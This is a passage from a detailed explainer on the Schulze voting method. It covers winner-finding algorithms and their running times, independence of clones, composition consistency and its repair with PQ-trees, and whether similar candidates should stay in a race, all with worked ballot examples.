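For years, people who worked on the method treated this equivalence as known. Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026), in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*, call it folklore and offer what they believe is its first formal proof. However, the three-part argument above appeared in 2021 in *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*, which uses it to prove that a fast algorithm finds the right winners. That paper doesn't mention the Schwartz set, but its algorithm keeps exactly the groups that make up that set. Its proof is also more general, because it allows tied ranks and covers all four measures of strength, whereas Goto and colleagues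 assume that every voter ranks all the candidates without ties.

Their algorithm, SuccessiveDicut, works as follows:

1. Draw a link from one candidate to another whenever at least one voter prefers the first to the second. Keep only the top group.
2. Find the smallest number of supporters on any remaining link, and delete every link with that number.
3. Find the top groups among the remaining candidates and discard everyone else.
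4. Repeat the second and third steps until no links remain. The survivors are the winners.

The name refers to a directed cut, a division of the candidates into two groups where the links between them run in only one direction. In the 21-voter election, the algorithm first deletes the six minority links, with 2, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 supporters, which eliminates nobody. It then deletes the links with 11 and 12 supporters, as CSSD does, and only D remains. Applying the same procedure to the discarded groups ranks the other candidates.

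Goto and colleagues also use the result to argue that Schulze's rule implements an idea of Condorcet's. When majority propositions contradict one another, Condorcet proposed rejecting the least-supported ones. He also distinguished contradictions in the whole set from contradictions in the part needed to choose a winner. The dropping procedure fits this description well, but that doesn't establish what Condorcet intended. Peyton Young read him as looking for the most probable complete ranking, which leads to a different rule.

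The new paper derives an independence property called Schwartz-IIA, under which removing a candidate outside the Schwartz set does not change the winners. The proof establishes a weaker property than the name suggests, because the paper defines the Schwartz set using the first step's links, and one supporter is enough to create a link. A candidate is therefore outside the set only if every voter ranks them below every member of the top group.

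The property fails with the usual Schwartz set, which is based on victories. In the earlier election, two voters rank A, C, B, one ranks C, B, A and one ranks B, A, C. The Schwartz set contains only A, who is also the sole Schulze winner. Removing C, who is outside the Schwartz set, leaves only the 2-to-2 tie between A and B, so both win.

Schulze had already proved a similar property that does hold, which is that removing candidates outside the Smith set leaves the winners unchanged. Any path between two members of the set that goes through an outsider includes a loss where it re-enters the set. At least one direct link between the two members is a victory or a tie, so the stronger of their two best paths is at least that strong and never has to go through an outsider. In particular, removing a candidate who loses to everyone does not change the winners. Goto and colleagues also reach this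 conclusion, but they infer it from Schwartz-IIA, which is too narrow to support it because a candidate can lose to everyone and still have a few supporters against each rival.

### How fast a computer can find the winner

The basic algorithm takes time proportional to m³ for m candidates. Before 2021, the fastest known approach used advanced matrix multiplication and took about m^2.69. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* reduced this to an expected m² log⁴ m. Its algorithm deletes links from weakest to strongest and uses a data structure to track which candidates can still reach one another, so it doesn't have to search the whole network after every deletion. The time is an expected value because the algorithm makes random choices, which affect its running time but not its answer. Little further improvement is possible, since just reading the head-to-head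 table takes time proportional to m².

Goto and colleagues still listed this as the fastest known algorithm in June 2026. Their own method takes time proportional to m³ log m in a simple version and about m^2.67 in a more sophisticated one, so it offers a different way to understand the rule but not a faster way to compute the result.

The formula is misleading for real elections because, with base-2 logarithms and no allowance for constant factors, m² log⁴ m falls below m³ only when there are more than 65,536 candidates. Schulze suggests a more practical shortcut: check whether the minimax winner is also the Schulze winner, which is nearly always true in random simulations, and check other candidates only if necessary. Each check takes time proportional to m² because the program needs only the paths that start or end with that candidate.

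In most elections, filling in the head-to-head table takes longer than finding the paths. With 1,000 voters and ten candidates, a straightforward count makes 45,000 comparisons to build the table, and the basic algorithm then finds the paths in 720 steps. The 2021 paper gives a faster way to build the table but also shows that this stage is hard to avoid. When there are about as many voters as candidates, finding a winner from the ballots in substantially less than m^2.5 time would also speed up a matrix-comparison problem that nobody had solved that fast in 30 years.

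## What does independence of clones mean, and does the method satisfy it?

A rule is independent of clones if extra copies of a candidate cannot change which side wins. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) introduced the idea with a story about Tideman running for class treasurer at age twelve. His only rival was a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

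Copies can also help a candidate, and a useful criterion has to rule out this effect too. The Borda count gives candidates one point for each rival ranked below them on each ballot. If five voters prefer B to A and four prefer A to B, B wins by 5 points to 4. If A′ then joins the race and every voter ranks it just below A, A gets 13 points, B gets 10 and A′ gets 4, so A wins.

### The definition

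A clone set is a group of at least two candidates, but not all of them, such that every voter ranks each candidate outside the group either above all its members or below all of them. Voters may disagree about the order within the group, or rank some members as equals.

*Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) splits the criterion into two parts. Suppose one member of a clone set withdraws and the ballots otherwise stay the same.

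1. If at least one member of the set was among the winners, at least one remaining member must be among them now. If no member was, none may be now.
2. Each outsider must be among the winners now if they were before, and only then.

Adding a clone is the same change in reverse. "Among the winners" allows for ties.

The 1987 wording of the first part was less precise: a clone wins if and only if some clone wins after one of them leaves. Read literally, this would require all the clones to win whenever one does, even a clone whom every voter ranks below another. The 1989 version requires only that some clone wins. Composition consistency, a stronger property, also addresses which clone wins.

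Zavist and Tideman would have liked a rule's choices to stay consistent whatever the list of candidates, but majority cycles make that impossible for any practical rule. Independence of clones preserves part of that consistency, and some rules can satisfy it. Tideman examined thirteen earlier rules, and only two satisfied it. One was the alternative vote, also called instant-runoff voting, which can reject a Condorcet winner. The other elects the whole Schwartz set, so it declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top.

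Not everyone considers independence of clones a merit. Schulze reports that the voting theorist Dan Felsenthal refuses to discuss the Schulze method because it has this property.

### Clones need not be alike

The definition mentions only rankings. Zavist and Tideman justify the word "clone" by picturing candidates as points in a space of political attributes. If all voters see two candidates at the same point, nobody has a reason to rank a third between them. But candidates at different points can also form a clone set if no voter happens to have the preferences that would separate them.

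Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives* gives an example with two voters. One ranks A, B, C and the other ranks C, B, A. A and B form a clone set, and so do B and C. The ballots don't show whether B is a copy of A, of C or of neither.

Candidates can also look alike without being clones. According to Schulze, opponents of Boris Vishnevsky, a candidate in the 2021 election to the Legislative Assembly of Saint Petersburg, recruited two lookalikes who legally took his name and grew beards like his. The real Vishnevsky received 11,062 votes, the lookalikes received 608 and 510, and a fourth candidate won with 12,412. On ranked ballots, a supporter who could tell the three apart would probably have ranked the real Vishnevsky first and the lookalikes last, so the three would not have been a clone set. A supporter who could not tell them apart might have ranked a lookalike first, and no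 method of counting rankings can correct that mistake.

True clones are more likely in referendums, where it is easy to draft several nearly identical proposals. Schulze's example is the 1969 vote on a name for a newly merged Canadian city. "Thunder Bay" won with 15,870 votes, ahead of "Lakehead" with 15,302 and "The Lakehead" with 8,377. The two Lakehead names together received about 60% of the vote. They were probably near-clones, but the ballots recorded only first choices, so nobody can check.

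### Nine voters and three copies

Suppose five voters prefer A to B and four prefer B to A. A wins under any rule that respects majorities. Now suppose A1, A2 and A3 replace A, and the nine voters rank the candidates as follows.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A1, A2, A3, B |
| 2 | A2, A3, A1, B |
| 1 | A3, A1, A2, B |
| 1 | B, A1, A2, A3 |
| 1 | B, A2, A3, A1 |
| 2 | B, A3, A1, A2 |

The A's form a clone set, because every voter ranks B either above or below all three. Three voters rank the A's in the order A1, A2, A3; three in the order A2, A3, A1; and three in the order A3, A1, A2. This gives a cycle in which A1 beats A2, A2 beats A3 and A3 beats A1, each by 6 to 3. Each of the A's also beats B by 5 to 4.

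Each A clone's worst defeat is now 6 to 3, while B's is only 5 to 4. Minimax therefore elects B, even though B loses to every other candidate and would have lost if A had run without clones.

It takes three clones to do this. If A3 withdraws, A1 beats A2 by 6 to 3 and B by 5 to 4, and wins. Tideman showed that minimax is always safe against pairs of clones, because at least one of the two does not lose to the other and so keeps the same worst defeat as before. He also thought the harmful cases were extremely improbable, and wrote that minimax's simplicity might be worth the small loss of protection for all but the most sophisticated electorates.

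Under the Schulze method, each clone has a direct link to B with a strength of 5. Every path from B starts with a link that has only four supporters, so no path from B to a clone has a strength of more than 4. Each clone therefore defeats B by 5 to 4, just as A did. The cycle links every clone to every other with a strength of 6, so the clones tie, and the tie-break picks one of them as the winner.

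### Why the copies do not affect anyone else

Tideman concluded that a rule can be independent of clones only if it ignores the strength of the cycle among the clones when choosing between them and an outsider. Schulze proves that comparing paths meets this condition. The proof also appears in a 2017 draft with the same title as the 2011 journal article, *A New Monotonic, Clone-Independent, Reversal Symmetric, and Condorcet-Consistent Single-Winner Election Method* (Schulze 2017).

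Suppose a clone set replaces A, and each voter ranks every clone against the outsiders exactly as they ranked A. Schulze's claim is that the defeats carry over:

- An outsider who defeated A now defeats every clone, and an outsider who did not now defeats none.
- Every clone defeats the same outsiders as A did.
- The outsiders defeat one another exactly as before.

The proof begins with the head-to-head counts. Everyone who preferred an outsider C to A now prefers C to every clone, and everyone who preferred A to C now prefers every clone to C, so the counts between C and each clone are the same as the old counts between C and A. The counts between outsiders do not change. Because the strength of a link depends only on its two counts, each link between an outsider and a clone is as strong as the old link between that outsider and A. This holds for margins, winning votes and the other measures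 of strength.

Therefore, no path strength involving an outsider can fall. Any path between two outsiders that avoided A still exists. In a path that went through A, any clone can take A's place without changing the path's strength. Likewise, a path that started or ended at A can now start or end at any clone.

The strengths cannot rise either. The only new paths are those that visit several clones, perhaps leaving the set and coming back. If such a path runs between two outsiders, we can shorten it by replacing everything from the first clone through the last with A. The links into and out of A are as strong as the links into the first clone and out of the last. All the other links in the shortened path were already in the longer one, so the shortened path's weakest link is at least as strong as the longer path's. The shortened path existed before the clones were added, so the longer one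 cannot be stronger than the best old path.

The same cut works when a path starts or ends in the set. If the path ends at a clone, we keep only the part up to the first clone it reaches. If it starts at a clone, we keep only the part from the last clone it visits. In both cases, A replaces the one clone left on the path.

In the sixty-voter election where three copies replaced A, cutting the extra copy out of a path from C to B leaves its strength unchanged. The path C, A1, A2, B has links with 36, 40 and 39 supporters, and the shortened path C, A, B has links with 36 and 39, so both have a strength of 36. The 40-to-20 victories among the copies, which made them lose under minimax, do not affect the strength of C's path to B. In path strength, A defeated both B and C by 39 to 36 before it was replaced, and so does every copy.

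The strengths of paths to, from and between outsiders are therefore unchanged, which proves the three statements about defeats. We still need to find the winners.

If an outsider defeated A, they now defeat every clone, so no clone wins. If no outsider defeated A, none defeats any clone, so a clone can lose only to another clone. Because defeats never form a cycle, at least one clone is undefeated by the others and is therefore a winner. An outsider is undefeated after the change only if they were undefeated before, because the clones defeat exactly the outsiders A defeated.

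Zavist and Tideman's criterion is about removing one clone at a time, while Schulze's claim is about replacing one candidate, A, with a whole set of clones. Under Schulze's claim, an election with three clones and an election with two of them both have the same winners outside the set as the election with A alone. Removing one of the three clones therefore doesn't change which outside candidates win or whether a clone wins.

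The proof does not cover the strengths of paths from one clone to another, which may pass through candidates outside the clone set. It therefore does not establish which clone wins.

After its first step, the proof uses only the head-to-head counts, so it also covers some candidates who are not clones. If one voter ranks A1, B, A2 and another ranks A2, B, A1, both place B between A1 and A2, so A1 and A2 are not clones, yet each candidate ties with B by 1 to 1. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) calls such candidates pseudo-clones and uses them to show that the Schulze method fails a stricter test, which concerns how a count proceeds step by step. Ranked pairs passes because it accepts one victory per round, and so does the single transferable vote, which eliminates one candidate per round. The paper argues that the Schulze method has no natural rounds, because any count has to choose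 an order in which to compare path strengths. This result concerns the procedure, so it does not contradict Schulze's theorem about who wins.

### Equal rankings and blanks

Schulze's theorem allows voters to rank an outsider (a candidate who isn't one of the clones) equal to the clones, which Tideman's definition of a clone set forbids. But a voter who ranks an outsider equal to one clone must rank that outsider equal to all of them, and therefore must also rank the clones equal to one another.

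This condition matters when voters leave candidates unranked, because unranked candidates count as tied for last place. Suppose the nine voters above list only their first choices. Two rank only A1, two rank only A2, one ranks only A3 and four rank only B. The voters who rank only A1 tie A2 and A3 with B, so the A's are no longer a clone set. B beats A1 and A2 by 4 to 2, and A3 by 4 to 1. B is now the Condorcet winner and wins under the Schulze method, even though five of the nine voters chose one of the A's.

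This is ordinary vote splitting, and the theorem does not rule it out. To avoid it, an organisation needs its voters to rank all the similar candidates they prefer to the rest, not just their favourite.

Exact ties between candidates cause a different difficulty. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, so that both win. Three clones then replace A, and in each group one voter ranks them A1, A2, A3, another A2, A3, A1, and the third A3, A1, A2. The clones beat one another in a cycle, each time by 4 to 2, and each ties with B by 3 to 3. Under the Schulze method, all four candidates tie for first place. B is the only candidate whom nobody beats head to head, but Schulze points out that a rule that elected B alone for that reason could not be independent of clones, because A was among the winners and none of A's clones would be.

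This satisfies the criterion, but drawing lots among the four tied candidates would give the A's a three in four chance of winning, whereas A alone had a one in two chance. Tideman suggested drawing a ballot at random instead and electing the tied candidate ranked highest on it. Three of the six ballots favour the A's, so their chance stays at one in two.

### How ties defeated ranked pairs

Tideman introduced both the criterion and the ranked pairs method in his 1987 paper. He proved that ranked pairs is independent of clones if no two candidates tie head to head and no two victories have the same margin, except victories between an outsider and members of the same clone set. He found no example in which ties caused a failure, conjectured that none existed, and invited others to look for a proof or a counterexample.

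Zavist and Tideman published a counterexample two years later. It has nine voters and seven candidates, A to F plus B′, a clone of B. Ten of the head-to-head victories are by 6 to 3, and the other eleven are by 5 to 4. Ranked pairs accepts stronger victories first, but this does not determine the order of the ten 6-to-3 victories. The 1987 version considered every order and declared a tie among all the candidates who won under at least one order.

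Whether A can win depends on the clone. F beats A by 6 to 3, so A can win only if the rule skips that victory, which it does only if it has already accepted a chain of victories from A to F. Without B′, the only such chain among the 6-to-3 victories runs from A through D, E and B to F. Accepting it puts B below D. C beats D by 6 to 3 and beats A by 5 to 4, and no accepted chain runs from A to C, so C finishes first.

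With B′ on the ballot, the chain can run through B′ instead, which places B′ below D and leaves B free to finish above D. A beats B and B beats C, each by 5 to 4. If the rule accepts these two victories before C's equally narrow victory over A, it must skip C's victory, and A wins. Adding the clone has turned A, an outsider, from a loser into a possible winner.

The repair uses one voter's ranking to settle the order of equal victories. Within each pair of candidates, the one this voter prefers is listed first. The pairs are then sorted by the rank of their first member on that voter's ballot, and pairs with the same first member are sorted by the rank of their second. Zavist and Tideman proved that, with this tie-break, no outsider can end up between two clones in the final ranking, and that ranked pairs is independent of clones in every case.

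On the same nine ballots, the Schulze method elects C alone, with or without B′. C has a path of strength 6 to every other candidate, starting with its victory over D. No other candidate has a path to C stronger than 5, because C's defeats are all 5 to 4. The basic method avoids the problem because it compares path strengths without putting equal links in order.

The two versions of ranked pairs are easy to confuse. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) lists ranked pairs and the Schulze method among the few well-studied ranking rules that meet the criterion, and mentions in a footnote that the original version of ranked pairs does not. An organisation that copies the 1987 definition into its rules will therefore not get the full protection against clones that people now associate with ranked pairs.

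## Does the method choose the right candidate among clones?

The Schulze method usually chooses the right candidate among clones, but it can leave two clones tied for first place even though a majority prefers one of them. Independence of clones allows this because it only requires that some clone wins whenever one should.

### What the usual criterion leaves open

An election with twelve voters shows how much freedom the criterion gives a rule.

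| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

The single transferable vote (STV), which for one seat is the same as instant-runoff voting, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. It eliminates A2 first, with two votes. A1 then has five votes, B four and C three, so it eliminates C next. C's ballots all go to A1, who beats B by 8 to 4.

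Yet nine of the twelve voters prefer A2 to A1. Seven of those nine rank B or C first, so their preference for A2 over A1 hadn't been counted when A2 was eliminated. STV still satisfies independence of clones, and this result complies with it because A1 also wins if A2 withdraws.

The Schulze method elects A2 here. A2 beats A1 by 9 to 3, and A1's strongest path to A2, through B and C, has a strength of only 7.

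*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) argues that a rule should do more than satisfy the usual criterion. Clones all have the same relationship to each candidate outside their group, but voters can still tell them apart, so a rule should use the ballots' rankings among the clones.

### Composition consistency

In 1996, Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier proposed a stronger criterion called composition consistency. It compares the ordinary count with a two-stage count. For the two-stage count, all the candidates are divided into clone sets, and a candidate without a clone is treated as a set of one.

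1. Replace each set with a single candidate and apply the rule.
2. Apply the rule again inside each winning set, ignoring everyone else.

A rule is composition-consistent if the two-stage count always gives the same winners as the ordinary count, however one divides the candidates. If f(R) stands for the winners on the ballots R, the condition is

f(R) = the union of f(R restricted to K), over all sets K that win the first stage.

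The definition also requires the rule to ignore the candidates' names.

Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, prove that every rule with this property is independent of clones. If one clone withdraws and others remain, the first stage doesn't change, so the same sets win. STV is independent of clones but lacks the property. In the twelve-voter election, the A's win the first stage and A2 wins the second by 9 to 3, but an ordinary STV count elects A1.

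### Fifteen voters and a tie

The same paper proves that the Schulze method also fails, using these fifteen ballots.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | B, C, A, D |
| 5 | D, C, B, A |
| 2 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, C, B |

B and C are clones, because every voter ranks them next to each other. There is no other clone set.

| Link | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 11 to 4 | 7 |
| C beats A | 11 to 4 | 7 |
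| A beats D | 10 to 5 | 5 |
| D beats B | 9 to 6 | 3 |
| D beats C | 9 to 6 | 3 |
| B beats C | 8 to 7 | 1 |

B beats C directly by a margin of 1, but the path B, A, D, C has margins of 7, 5 and 3, so its strength is 3. The path C, A, D, B has the same margins, so the two clones tie. Both defeat A by 7 to 3 and D by 5 to 3 on path strength, so both win.

In the two-stage count, the pair {B, C} wins against A and D, and B then beats C by 8 to 7, so B is the only winner. The ordinary count also makes C a winner, so the method is not composition-consistent. These figures match the calculation in the paper's appendix, which uses different letters for the candidates. Because every voter ranks every candidate, the other measures of strength produce the same tie.

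These results are consistent with Schulze's theorem that the method is independent of clones. If C withdraws, B wins, and if B withdraws, C wins. A and D lose in every case, as the theorem requires.

More voters don't make this tie less likely. If each of the fifteen ballots stood for a thousand people, B and C would still tie, even though B had a majority of 1,000 over C. Schulze's result that ties become rare in large electorates depends on links seldom having equal strength, but D's links to B and C are equally strong because B and C are clones.

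### Why clones tie but never change places

Berker and colleagues explain the tie by noting that neither of the strongest paths between B and C uses the direct link between them. The vote on that link therefore has no effect.

This can happen in any clone set. A path from one clone to another either stays among the clones or leaves the set and comes back. Outsiders have the same links to every clone, so the strongest route out and back has the same strength, say e, whichever two clones it connects. A path that mixes the two kinds can't be stronger than e either, because it includes a trip outside. For clones X and Y,

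P[X,Y] = max( strength of the best path among the clones, e ).

X therefore defeats Y in the full election only if X would also defeat Y in an election among the clones alone, with a path to Y stronger than e. Outsiders can erase a defeat between clones but not reverse it. When a clone set wins, the Schulze winners always include its rightful winners by the two-stage count, and may include others. STV made a worse mistake in the twelve-voter election by electing the wrong clone outright.

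The method chooses the right clone in an example based on the earlier 21-voter election that D won. *Obvious Independence of Clones* adds a clone, D′, whom 16 of the 21 voters prefer to D. The strongest path from D to D′ runs through B, A and C and has a strength of 12. Since 16 is more than 12, D′ defeats D and wins alone. (The paper names D as the winner, but its table of path strengths shows that D′ wins.) If only 11 or 12 voters had preferred D′, the clones would have tied.

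Clones can tie despite a majority preference between them only if there is also a chain of victories leading out of the clone set and back into it through at least two outsiders. If the clones beat every outsider head to head, no such chain exists, and the method chooses among them as if nobody else were running.

### Does Schulze's tie-break solve the problem?

Schulze concedes that the basic rule violates composition consistency, but claims that the rule satisfies it when combined with his tie-breaking procedure, which puts equally strong links in a strict order before the count. He also words the criterion differently, requiring the result within a clone set to agree with the result of applying the method to that set alone.

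The procedure needs no random choice on the fifteen ballots. As in the earlier 19-voter election, it orders D's two equally strong victories by comparing the losers, B and C. B beats C by 8 to 7, so D's victory over C counts as stronger, which makes B's path to C stronger than C's path to B. B is therefore the only winner, as in the two-stage count.

So both claims about this election are correct. Berker and colleagues analyse the rule that returns every undefeated candidate, while Schulze's claim is about a rule that then separates them. An organisation that adopts the basic rule and draws lots among the winners would give C an even chance against B, even though a majority prefers B to C.

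The tie-break can't satisfy every version of composition consistency, though. In the version that *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* uses for rules that involve chance, a candidate's probability of winning should equal the clone set's probability of winning multiplied by the candidate's probability within the set. If a clone set has a one in two chance of winning and B has a two in three chance within it, B should have a one in three chance overall.

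Take the earlier pair of ballots in which one voter ranks A, B, C and the other C, B, A. Every pair of candidates ties. Schulze's procedure shuffles the ballots and lets the first one order the equal links, so A and C each win half the time and B never wins. The two-stage count gives different chances if each stage uses a fresh draw:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze's tie-break | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
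| Two stages, with A and B as clones | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two stages, with B and C as clones | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

No single set of chances can match both of the last two rows. Any rule that settles an exact tie between two candidates with a fair draw has this problem. The contradiction goes away if both stages use the same shuffled ballots. When the ballot A, B, C comes first, the pair {A, B} wins the first stage and A wins the second. When the other ballot comes first, C wins under either division.

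Berker and colleagues find the same pattern with ranked pairs. The version that uses one fixed voter's ranking to order equal victories is composition-consistent, but it doesn't treat all voters alike. If the voter is chosen at random, the method treats all voters alike but is no longer composition-consistent, at least when the criterion is applied to the chances of winning. The version that declares a tie among everyone who could win with some voter's ranking isn't composition-consistent either. On the two ballots above, it elects A and C, while the two-stage count elects all three candidates.

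They also prove that no rule producing full rankings can be composition-consistent and treat all voters alike. The two ballots again show why. Such a rule has to accept both orders when two candidates tie exactly. If A and B count as the clones, the possible results are A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B; and C, B, A. If B and C count as the clones, A, C, B is possible and B, A, C is not, so the rule can't satisfy both requirements. With an odd number of voters, no two candidates can tie exactly, so this obstacle doesn't arise.

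On the fifteen ballots, ranked pairs doesn't need a special voter. It accepts the victories of B and C over A, then A's victory over D. It skips D's victories over B and C because each would complete a cycle. It then accepts the last remaining victory, B's 8-to-7 win over C, so B wins the election.

### Can people watch the protection at work?

Even if a rule resists clones, candidates and voters may not believe that it does. A candidate might still withdraw to avoid hurting an ally, or to avoid being blamed if the ally loses. *Obvious Independence of Clones* examines whether someone following the count could see that the clones make no difference.

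The idea comes from the economist Shengwu Li's work on auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is the best strategy, but bidders have to think through hypothetical cases to see why. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder remains, each bidder only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. The two auctions lead to the same result, but the best strategy is much easier to recognise in the second.

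To carry this over to voting, the paper defines a "clocked election", a count that eliminates one candidate at a time and meets four conditions:

1. Removing all but one member of a clone set leaves the order of elimination among the other candidates unchanged, and the remaining clone takes the place of the last clone to go out.
2. An observer who reads the record of the count so far, but can do only a small, fixed amount of calculation, can't be certain of any later elimination.
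3. Renaming the candidates changes only the names in the result.
4. The last candidate left is the winner under the voting rule.

A rule is obviously independent of clones if some clocked election produces its winners. Without the second condition, every clone-independent rule would qualify, because the counters could work out the final ranking in private and then read it out from the bottom.

STV passes because when a clone is eliminated, its votes go to another clone as long as one remains. In the twelve-voter election, STV eliminates A2, C and B. If A2 never runs, it still eliminates C and B.

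For ranked pairs, the count eliminates a candidate when the rule first accepts a victory over them, since nobody with an accepted defeat can win. On the fifteen ballots, it eliminates A first, then D, then C. Without C, it eliminates A, then D. Clones have the same links to outsiders, so adding a clone doesn't change which of the corresponding victories the rule accepts or skips.

In the argument against the Schulze method, once a comparison of two paths shows that X defeats Y, even an observer with little computing power knows that Y can't win. The count must therefore eliminate Y before comparing anyone new, and it needs an order for adding candidates. The third condition rules out an order based on their names, so the paper concludes that the order has to come from the head-to-head table.

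The proof then uses two pseudo-clones, A and B, who tie with each other and lose to everyone else by the same counts. Suppose A gains a clone, A*, and beats it. In a separate election, B gains a clone, B*, and beats it by the same amount. The two head-to-head tables are identical except that A and B have swapped places, so the orders of elimination must be identical after the same swap.

If the last of A's clones goes out before B in one election, the last of B's clones must go out before A in the other. By the first condition, A must then go out before B in the original election and B must go out before A, which is a contradiction. Starting from the opposite order gives the same contradiction, so no clocked election exists for the Schulze method.

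This result is a weaker contrast with ranked pairs than it looks. In the original election, every other candidate beats A and B by equal amounts, so under ranked pairs, too, the table doesn't determine which of the two to eliminate first. The paper assumes elsewhere that ties don't occur, and its proof that ranked pairs passes doesn't cover this case. The argument still supports the paper's more modest point that the Schulze method has no natural rounds.

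The 2022 definition is not the same as composition consistency, because STV meets the definition but fails composition consistency. Berker and colleagues were therefore mistaken when they later described the two as identical. The twelve-voter election shows the difference, because eliminating A2 early leaves the contest between the A's, B and C undisturbed but removes the clone most voters prefer.

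### Repairing the rule with a tree of clones

Clone sets can nest or overlap, so a two-stage count needs a way to decide which sets to combine first. Berker and colleagues record all the clone sets on the ballots in a structure called a PQ-tree. The repaired count works down from the top of the tree, choosing a branch at each step.

At a P-node, the branches don't form any smaller clone sets with one another. The count treats each branch as one candidate, applies the original rule and continues down the winning branch. At a Q-node, every voter ranks the branches in one fixed order or its reverse, so any group of neighbouring branches is a clone set, and comparing the first two branches is enough. If the first wins, it would also beat all the others, so the count continues down it. If the second wins, most voters use the reverse order, so the count continues down the last branch. If they tie,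 the count continues down all the branches.

Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, D and another ranks D, C, A, B. Both rank A directly above B, so A and B form one branch. The top of the tree then has the branches {A, B}, C and D, and it is a Q-node because the voters rank these branches in opposite orders. On the fifteen ballots, the top is a P-node with the branches {B, C}, A and D. The Schulze method chooses {B, C}, and B then beats C by 8 to 7.

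The repair works for any rule that ignores candidates' names. The repaired rule still treats voters equally, and it still elects a Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise chooses from the Smith set. If the original rule always produces a single winner, so does the repaired one. The extra computing time is modest. Building the tree takes time proportional to the number of voters times the cube of the number of candidates, and the original rule then runs at most once per candidate on smaller elections. Heitzig proposed a similar repair in 2002 but did not specify the order in which to combine the sets.

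The main drawback is that a small change to the ballots can change the tree. As a result, extra support can hurt a winner under the repaired rule, which can't happen under the Schulze method. For example, suppose one of the six voters who rank B, C, A, D instead ranks B, A, C, D. B and C are no longer clones, so the repaired rule gives the same result as the Schulze method and elects them both. If that voter then moves C up one place, B and C become clones again, and C loses its share of first place because the repaired rule elects only B.

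Candidates with no chance of winning can also affect the repaired result. If a candidate E is added to the original fifteen ballots, and one voter ranks B, E, C, A, D while everyone else puts E last, E loses to every rival by at least 14 to 1. But E separates B from C on one ballot, so the repaired rule finds no clone set and the result is a tie between B and C. The unrepaired method elects both B and C whether or not E runs, because candidates outside the Smith set don't affect its result.

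Berker and colleagues show that the repaired rule keeps weaker versions of both guarantees, which cover only changes that leave the clone sets intact. This restriction makes sense if clones reflect a lasting similarity between candidates that an individual ballot wouldn't disturb, but it is harder to defend when one unusual ranking can hide the similarity. Berker and colleagues also acknowledge that exact clone sets are unlikely in political elections. They expect the repair to be more useful where copies are easy to make, as with drafts of a text or slightly altered AI models ranked by their scores on a set of tests.

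### Should a similar candidate stay in the race?

Berker and colleagues also study candidates who can choose whether to run. They assume that each candidate most wants to win and otherwise prefers a winner who is as close as possible. The distance between two candidates is the size of the smallest clone set that contains both, minus one. In the twelve-voter election, the distance between A1 and A2 is 1. B is 3 away from each of them, because the only clone set that contains B and either A1 or A2 is the full list of four candidates.

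Under first-past-the-post, A2 should withdraw. With everyone running, B wins with four votes to three for A1, three for C and two for A2. If A2 withdraws, A1 wins with five.

If a rule is independent of clones and always chooses one winner, no candidate can do better by withdrawing. Suppose Y would win if X stayed out, and take the smallest clone set containing both. Since Y wins without X, independence of clones requires that some member of that set also win when X runs. Running therefore can't give X a more distant winner, meaning one outside the set. This applies to the Schulze method if the tie-break also preserves independence of clones.

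In general, there is no such guarantee. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved in 2001 that if candidates may have any preferences about their rivals, only a dictatorship can both elect a candidate whom every voter ranks first and ensure that no candidate gains by leaving a race in which everyone else runs. The more favourable result assumes that candidates prefer their clones to their other rivals.

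Even then, a cautious candidate may not see that running is safe. Suppose A1 must decide without knowing what the others will do. The worst result of running is that B withdraws and C wins. The best result of staying out is that A2 wins. A1 might therefore conclude that staying out is safer, although running is never worse for any fixed set of choices by the other candidates. Berker and colleagues give this example for STV, and the Schulze method produces the same winners in both cases.

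With a composition-consistent rule, the organisers can use the tree to remove the doubt. They wait until the count reaches the branch directly above a candidate before asking whether that candidate will run. By then, the smallest clone set containing the candidate has already won. If A1 runs, the worst possible result is that A2 wins, which is also the best possible result if A1 stays out. Li calls such a choice "obviously dominant", meaning that its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of any alternative.

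The same reasoning applies to party primaries. Under a composition-consistent rule, a party whose candidates form a clone set gets the same winner whether it puts all of them on the ballot or lets the same voters choose among them after the party has won. In the twelve-voter election under STV, A1 wins without a primary, but A2 would win one held among all twelve voters. On the fifteen ballots, the basic Schulze method produces a tie without a primary but elects B with one. Berker and colleagues suggest that such effects, or distrust of the rule, may help explain why the main American parties still hold primaries for elections that use STV to fill a single seat.

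The result is difficult to apply to ordinary public elections. The organisers need the ballots to build the tree, so voters would have to rank everyone who might run before the candidates decided whether to run. Parties may also have practical reasons to support only one candidate, such as a limited campaign budget. And candidates can be clones even if they have nothing in common. If every voter puts two extremists from opposite sides in the last two places, the two form a clone set, but neither is likely to see the other's victory as the next best thing to winning.

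## Does the protection extend to candidates who are similar but not clones?

The protection extends to similar candidates only if the result isn't too close. Even in an election with thousands of voters, a single ballot that ranks someone else between two similar candidates removes the guarantee of independence of clones. Schulze gives a 30-voter example of what can then go wrong.

| Voters | Ranking |
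|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, D, E, C |
| 5 | A, D, E, B, C |
| 1 | A, D, E, C, B |
| 2 | B, A, D, E, C |
| 2 | B, D, E, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B, D, E |
| 6 | C, B, A, D, E |
| 2 | D, B, E, C, A |
| 5 | D, E, C, A, B |

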